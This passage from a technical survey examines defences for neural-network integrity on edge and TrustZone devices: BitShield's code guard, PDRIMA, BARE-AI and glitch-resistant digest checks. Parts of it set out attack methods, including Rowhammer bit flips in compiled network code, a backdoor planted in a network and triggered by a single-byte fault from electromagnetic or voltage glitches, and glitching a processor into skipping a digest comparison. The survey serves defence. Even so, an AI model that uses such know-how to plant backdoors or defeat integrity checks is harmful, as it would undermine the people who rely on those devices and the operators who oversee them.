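The circuits also take up space on the chip. The schemes Xuan and colleagues compare both encrypt and check the data. A fast AES encryption circuit processes 16 bytes per clock cycle and needs 78,800 logic gates, while a smaller one needs 9,200 gates but takes 11 cycles to process the same 16 bytes. At 1 GHz, keeping up with the server accelerator's 20 GB per second would take 14 of the smaller circuits, or about 129,000 gates. Xuan and colleagues instead use a single AES circuit and stretch its output with a few extra gates. A device whose model is public could leave out the encryption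 and keep only the tags.

Error-correcting memory in many graphics cards already provides a simple check on every fetch. According to *GPUThor*, Nvidia's workstation cards appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The check byte lets the circuit correct one flipped bit and detect two, but if three bits flip, the circuit may "correct" the data to another wrong value and pass it on. In tests on four cards with error correction switched off, the researchers found 387 places with two flips in the same 16 bytes and two places with three.

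A circuit that verifies weights also has to block corrupted data as soon as it detects an error, or at least hold back every result that depends on that data. On the card tested with error correction switched on, the graphics processor shut down about 10 ms after a double flip was detected, and programs kept using the corrupted data until then.

*GPUBreach* reports that error correction can reduce speed by up to 10% and available memory by 6%, and that two cloud providers leave it off by default on some cards. Keyed 8-byte tags would use twice as much memory as error correction, but an attacker without the key would have only about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of getting an altered block accepted.

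Existing TrustZone devices have no such circuit. The closest substitute is the method described earlier, which copies the weights into secure memory, then checks and uses that copy. If that memory is on the processor chip rather than in DRAM, the copy is also safe from Rowhammer.

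## Faults outside the hashed weights: code, activations and the checker

A matching digest shows that the weights are intact. But the network's answer also depends on the program that runs it, the input, the values it computes along the way and several small pieces of stored data. An attacker can change any of these without changing the weights. They can also attack the comparison, so that the device accepts a digest that doesn't match.

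### Flipped bits in the network's code

Many developers run a network through a general library such as PyTorch, which reads a description of the network and calls a ready-made function for each layer. Others use a compiler such as TVM, which turns the network into a standalone program with its own machine code for every layer. That program stores its code and weights separately, so a hash of the weights doesn't cover the code.

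To measure how fragile this code is, Chen, Yuan and colleagues compiled 13 versions of three image classifiers and flipped every bit of the code, one at a time (*BITSHIELD*, 2025). On average, 2.9% of the bits were critical, meaning that flipping any one of them reduced the network to random guessing. One version of ResNet-50 had 12,070 critical bits in 43 KB of code. For about 80% of the critical bits, the flip also made the network give the same answer for most inputs.

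The critical bits lay throughout the code, so a developer can't protect it by hashing a few sensitive parts, as HASHTAG does with weights. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers lowered the share of critical bits to between 0.5% and 2.2%, but it made the code larger, and each program still had more than 11,000 critical bits.

A bit flip in the code can also disable an integrity check. In one example, a single flip changes a copy instruction to a return instruction, so the program skips the rest of the function, including any later checksum comparison.

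### BitShield's guard

BitShield checks an image classifier by calculating how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change for the classifier to give every class the same probability. An attack on the weights or the code tends to make this value unusually large or small.

Let y be the network's probabilities, u the uniform guess and w the last layer's weights. The guard computes the gradient

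g = ∂D(u, y)/∂w

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then adds up the absolute values in g. The developer computes this sum for every training image in advance and records the smallest, largest and average values, G_min, G_max and G_avg. At inference, the guard accepts sums between

L = G_min − e·(G_avg − G_min)

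U = G_max + e·(G_max − G_avg)

with a margin e of 0.3. If the training images gave sums from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, for example, the guard would accept anything from 1.1 to 11.5.

The guard is part of the same program, so an attacker could flip bits in it too. To make this harder, Chen and colleagues tie its calculation to a checksum of the code. The compiler combines some of the numbers W that the guard needs with the checksum c₀ of the intact code. At each inference, the program computes the current checksum c and uses it to undo the change:

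(W ⊕ c₀) ⊕ c

This equals W only if c = c₀. If someone has altered the code, the guard calculates with wrong numbers, and the sum will probably fall outside the accepted range. The compiler also spreads these operations over many instructions, so the attacker would have to change many of them at once. BitShield leaves the final comparison with L and U to the user's own program, which remains a weak point.

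A simpler check compares the code's checksum with the expected value before every layer and crashes the program if they differ. An attacker can disable it with a well-chosen bit flip, but it stops many attacks early.

### How well BitShield works

Chen and colleagues simulated Rowhammer on five types of DDR4 memory, with attackers who knew the network and every detail of BitShield. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without detection or a crash. Without BitShield, 98.75% of the attacks succeeded. With it, 2.49% did:

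| Outcome with BitShield | Attacks on code | Attacks on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker found no usable bits | 2,346 | 88 |
| Guard detected the attack | 1,254 | 2,225 |
| Checksum crashed the program | 1,257 | 0 |
| Attack did too little damage | 143 | 0 |
| Attack succeeded | 0 | 187 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The paper's main mitigation rate, 97.5%, includes many attacks that never started. In about a third of all cases, the attacker found no bit that could be flipped in memory and that BitShield would miss. Of the 5,066 attacks that went ahead, BitShield detected 93%.

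All the successful attacks were on weights. The attackers' success rate rose to about 15% when they avoided up to 90% of the weight bits that influence the guard most. A weight digest would detect these attacks as long as the flips remained in memory, so it covers BitShield's main weakness.

BitShield made inference 2.5% slower on average. The largest slowdown was 8.2%, for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, because the guard's work grows with the size of the last layer. In tests on two networks, it raised no false alarms on ordinary images, but on one of the networks it flagged 1.3% of images from unrelated collections.

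The secure world can also hash the code together with the weights, as VeCoDI does. This detects every lasting bit flip in the code, and the comparison runs outside the program under attack. At the 15 MB per second that Mao and Chang measured on a Raspberry Pi, hashing 43 KB of code takes about 3 ms. Hashing a general library takes longer because it contains far more code than a single network needs.

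### A hidden behaviour triggered by a physical fault

Chen and colleagues leave out attacks on intermediate values. The network overwrites these values at every inference, so an attacker would have to repeat the fault each time. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker would have to plan the fault separately for each input. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues avoid planning for each input in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) by preparing the network in advance.

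Before the device reaches its user, someone plants a hidden behaviour in the model, either by manipulating the training data or by editing the finished weights. The model works normally until one value in a feature map (the array of values that one layer passes to the next) becomes unusually high. An attacker near the device raises that value with a physical fault, and the network then gives the answer the attacker chose. The same fault works for any image.

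The fault changes a single byte of working data and leaves the stored weights unchanged, so their digest is the same before, during and after the attack.

Hommes and colleagues tested this on microcontrollers with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor, running small 8-bit networks that recognise handwritten digits or objects in small pictures. On one board, they used electromagnetic pulses from a probe held close to the chip. On another, they briefly disturbed the supply voltage. The table shows how often an attempt produced the intended value:

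| Fault location | Network | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | Digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer | Digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolutional layer | Digits | 17.8% | 100% |
| Second convolutional layer | Pictures | 5.8% | 100% |

Whenever the fault produced the intended value, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer. A low success rate doesn't protect the device much, because the attacker can try again. In an experiment with a success rate of 13%, the first success came after a median of six attempts.

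For the experiments, the researchers made the attack easier by adding a signal to the program that showed when the target operation was running. On a real product, the attacker would have to work out the timing from outside, for example from the chip's power consumption.

A weight digest reveals the hidden behaviour only if someone planted it after the developer made the reference digest, for example a distributor who edited the finished weights. The single-byte fault had no effect on a network without the hidden behaviour.

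Inspecting the model before signing it is not a reliable alternative. Hommes and colleagues tried four well-known tools for finding hidden behaviours. All four detected the version triggered through the digit network's input, but none detected the one in the second layer of the picture network. Most such tools look for a trigger in the input, which the second-layer version doesn't have.

### Computing everything twice

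One defence against these faults is to repeat the computation. To copy a byte x, the program adds a random number r and subtracts it again:

x = (x + r) − r

It does this twice with different random numbers and compares the results. It also reads the stored byte back to confirm that the copy succeeded. In 500 attempts with electromagnetic pulses, the protected program reported a fault 21.4% of the time, and no attempt succeeded.

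Applying the same idea to the multiplications would make the network roughly ten times slower, because one instruction becomes ten. Running the whole inference twice and comparing the answers would only double the time, and the attacker would have to produce the same fault in both runs. An attacker whose voltage glitches succeed almost every time might well manage that.

Some operations allow faster checks. Hommes and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a clock glitch cut short the softmax step, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. The network then put every input into the same class. The program can count the softmax loop's iterations and check that the probabilities add up to one. These checks take very little time but protect only the softmax step.

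### Inputs, scale factors and the network's structure

A developer can also leave smaller pieces of data out of the hashed region by mistake. The table gives rough estimates for a ResNet-50 with 8-bit weights. The weights take up about 25.5 MB, and hashing them at 15 MB per second would take 1.7 seconds:

| Data | Same at every inference? | Approximate size | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled code | Yes | 43 KB | 3 ms |
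| Scale factors and biases | Yes | 220 KB | 15 ms |
| Network structure | Yes, apart from memory addresses | 65 KB | 4 ms |
| Class names and decision thresholds | Yes, between updates | 20 KB | 1 ms |
| Input image | No | 150 KB | 10 ms |
| Feature maps | No | Up to 800 KB per layer | No reference exists |

Adding all the fixed data to the hashed region would lengthen the check by only about 23 ms, or 1.4%, so there is little reason to leave any of it out.

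Scale factors are especially important because each one applies to many weights. Suppose a channel's scale factor is 0.01, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping the lowest bit of its exponent changes it to 0.02, which doubles every weight in the channel. The stored integers don't change, so a digest of the integers alone still matches. Some 4-bit formats for language models store a 2-byte scale factor alongside every 32 weights, so a hash of the whole block covers both.

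The inference software uses the network's structure to determine which layers to run, in what order, and where to find their weights. An attacker who changes the structure could make the software skip a layer or read weights from another address. The copy of the structure in memory often contains addresses that differ each time the device starts, so the developer can't compute its reference digest in advance. Instead, the secure world could verify the file when the device loads it, then hash the copy in memory and use that digest as the reference until the next restart.

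Class names and thresholds affect what the device does with the network's output. A face-recognition lock might open if a similarity score exceeds 0.8. If an attacker lowers the threshold to 0.1, the lock will open for almost anyone, even though the network still computes the scores correctly.

Inputs have no reference digest because they are different every time. The secure world could read the camera directly, which requires a driver in the secure world. It could also hash the image when it arrives and again before releasing the result. The second hash would have to cover the copy that the network read to detect a fault like the one Hommes and colleagues caused in the input, because the original image was intact.

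### Why one skipped comparison defeats any digest

The program compares the SHA-256 digest with the reference and stops if they differ. If a glitch makes the processor skip the instruction that would stop the program, it continues as if the digests had matched. A longer digest or a secret key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to forge a digest.

The isolation of a TEE does not protect against glitching, because the secure world runs on the same chip that the glitch disturbs. Some TrustZone microcontrollers have protections against glitching, but attackers may be able to defeat them. *Oops..! I glitched it again!*, a 2023 paper by Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi cited by Hommes and colleagues, is about doing this with several glitches in a row.

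A common countermeasure is to repeat the comparison. If a glitch skips one comparison 20% of the time, it will skip two independent ones 4% of the time and three 0.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help much against a very reliable glitch, because one that skips a single comparison 99.9% of the time would still skip two 99.8% of the time.

Random delays make repetition more useful because the attacker can't predict when each comparison will happen. If each of two comparisons happens at one of 100 equally likely moments and the attacker can disturb only one moment per comparison, the chance of skipping both is at most 1 in 10,000. The attacker's equipment also has to recover between glitches. Hommes and colleagues needed at least 800 nanoseconds between full-strength pulses, but noted that other equipment is much faster.

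Developers also choose success codes that a fault is unlikely to produce. Many comparison functions return zero when two blocks of data are equal. In Hommes and colleagues' experiments, electromagnetic pulses often changed a byte to zero as the processor loaded or stored it, and such a fault could turn "different" into "equal". A safer program uses a fixed 32-bit pattern of mixed ones and zeros to indicate success and treats every other value as failure. It should also set the status to failure before the check, so that the result stays locked if a fault skips the check.

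A more thorough solution is to remove the comparison from the device and, as in BitShield, make a later step depend on the digest itself. The secure world could encrypt the last layer's weights with a key derived from a secret and the digest of all the other layers. If any of those layers changed, the key would be wrong and the last layer would decrypt to noise.

If the device has a network connection, the secure world could sign the digest it has just computed and send it to a server with the inference result. The server would compare it with the correct digest, so a glitch on the device couldn't affect the comparison. An attacker would have to make the device sign the correct digest instead of the one it computed, which is harder if the device doesn't store the correct digest.

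### When an attacker breaks into the secure world

An attacker who can exploit a bug in OP-TEE or a trusted application doesn't need a glitch. Mao and Chang designed PDRIMA with this possibility in mind, and it checks the secure world's own software while it runs. They point out that most monitoring systems for TrustZone use the secure world to watch the normal world. An earlier system, OPTEE-RA, checks trusted applications inside the secure world, but they consider its coverage too narrow.

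PDRIMA hashes OP-TEE's kernel when the device starts and each trusted application before it first runs. It then records important system calls and calls to trusted applications, along with their parameters and results. Once a set interval has passed, it hashes the unchanging parts of the software again and compares the digests with those from the first measurement. If they differ, PDRIMA blocks the current call or raises an alert.

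PDRIMA uses a list of rules to determine which events to measure. It applies the first rule that fits an event and ignores events that fit none. Like the reference list, the rules are part of the signed kernel image.

PDRIMA also keeps four running digests that summarise its log. Each new measurement m updates a digest R as follows:

R ← H(R ‖ m)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. To inspect the device, a server sends a fresh random number, and PDRIMA returns a signed message containing that number, the log and the four digests. A trusted third party can then recompute the digests from the log and compare its entries with the expected values.

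On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, PDRIMA increased OP-TEE's start-up time from 285 to 376 ms (32%) and the time to load a 51 KB trusted application from 63 to 88 ms (about 40%). For larger applications, loading time usually increased by 35% to 40%.

Mao and Chang give no timings for the repeated checks, but rehashing the kernel should take about 20 ms, as it did at start-up. That would add less than 1% to the time a full check of DeiT-Small's weights takes on the same board.

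PDRIMA's evaluation covers speed but includes no attacks. PDRIMA should be able to detect a trusted application altered in memory, because such applications run with fewer privileges than OP-TEE's kernel. But PDRIMA is part of that kernel, as are its log, running digests and signing key, so an attacker who controls the kernel could switch off the checks and still sign a clean report.

The repeated hashes also cover only code and data that should never change. An attacker could alter a variable that records whether the weights passed their check, and the hashes would not reveal it. The secure monitor has more privileges than OP-TEE and could hash OP-TEE's kernel from outside, but this would add code to the most privileged part of the system, where a bug does the most damage.

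PDRIMA's threat model also excludes physical attacks and changes in the check-to-use gap, so it offers no protection against a glitched comparison.

### Watching the activations from on-chip memory

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a network's activations, the values it produces as it runs. Counters built into the neural accelerator collect statistics for each layer, such as the share of values close to zero and the spread of all values. A small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with a profile of the clean network to detect tampering with the weights.

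The counters and the classifier need only a few kilobytes, so they fit in on-chip memory and registers that Rowhammer can't affect. The classifier is small enough that a designer could also build three copies and take a majority vote. On-chip storage doesn't protect against voltage glitches, which can disturb the monitor along with the rest of the chip.

BARE-AI can in principle detect changes that a weight digest misses. It monitors the inference, so it can react to a weight that an attacker changes and then restores before the next hash, or alters on the wires between memory and processor. Faulty code or a wrong scale factor should also distort the activations. However, the published detection tests flip bits only in weights, so it is unclear how well BARE-AI would detect other faults.

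The single-byte fault described above might be too small for the classifier to detect. In a layer with 10,000 outputs, changing one output from 0 to 127 raises the average by only 0.013. Later layers would change more as the hidden behaviour took effect, but nobody has tested whether the classifier would detect this.

Unlike a digest, BARE-AI makes mistakes in both directions:

| Change to the weights | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
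|---|---|---|
| One random flip | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| Eight random flips | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| Flips in the exponent of 32-bit weights | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Flips in the sign bit | 90–93% | 5% |
| Flips in the remaining bits | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| 100 flips in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model | 82% | Not given |
| 200 flips in BERT-Large, a language model | 74% | Not given |

The 91.3% reported for one random flip is hard to reconcile with the figures for the three groups of bits. In a 32-bit weight, 23 bits belong to the group with 70–75% accuracy, so a random flip will usually hit one of them. Weighting the three groups by their number of bits gives only about 79%. The tests may have used different networks or different numbers of flips.

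The false alarms would be a serious problem. If a 4% rate applied to each inference, a camera that classified ten images per second would raise a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average.

A false alarm can also do damage, because BARE-AI repairs each layer it flags by replacing every weight unusually far from the layer's average with that average. After a real attack, this works well for image classifiers. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%, but raised Llama-3.2-1B's only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. The repaired weights would also fail a later hash check, so a device that uses both methods should reload the weights from flash instead of repairing them.

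Rahaman and colleagues measured detection in software on a GPU, using three larger classifiers together. They did not report separate error rates for the small classifier intended for the chip. They estimate that the hardware would add less than 4% to chip area, less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to inference time, or 6% in a faster setting. Existing TrustZone devices don't have these counters, so a developer could use BARE-AI only on a newly designed accelerator.
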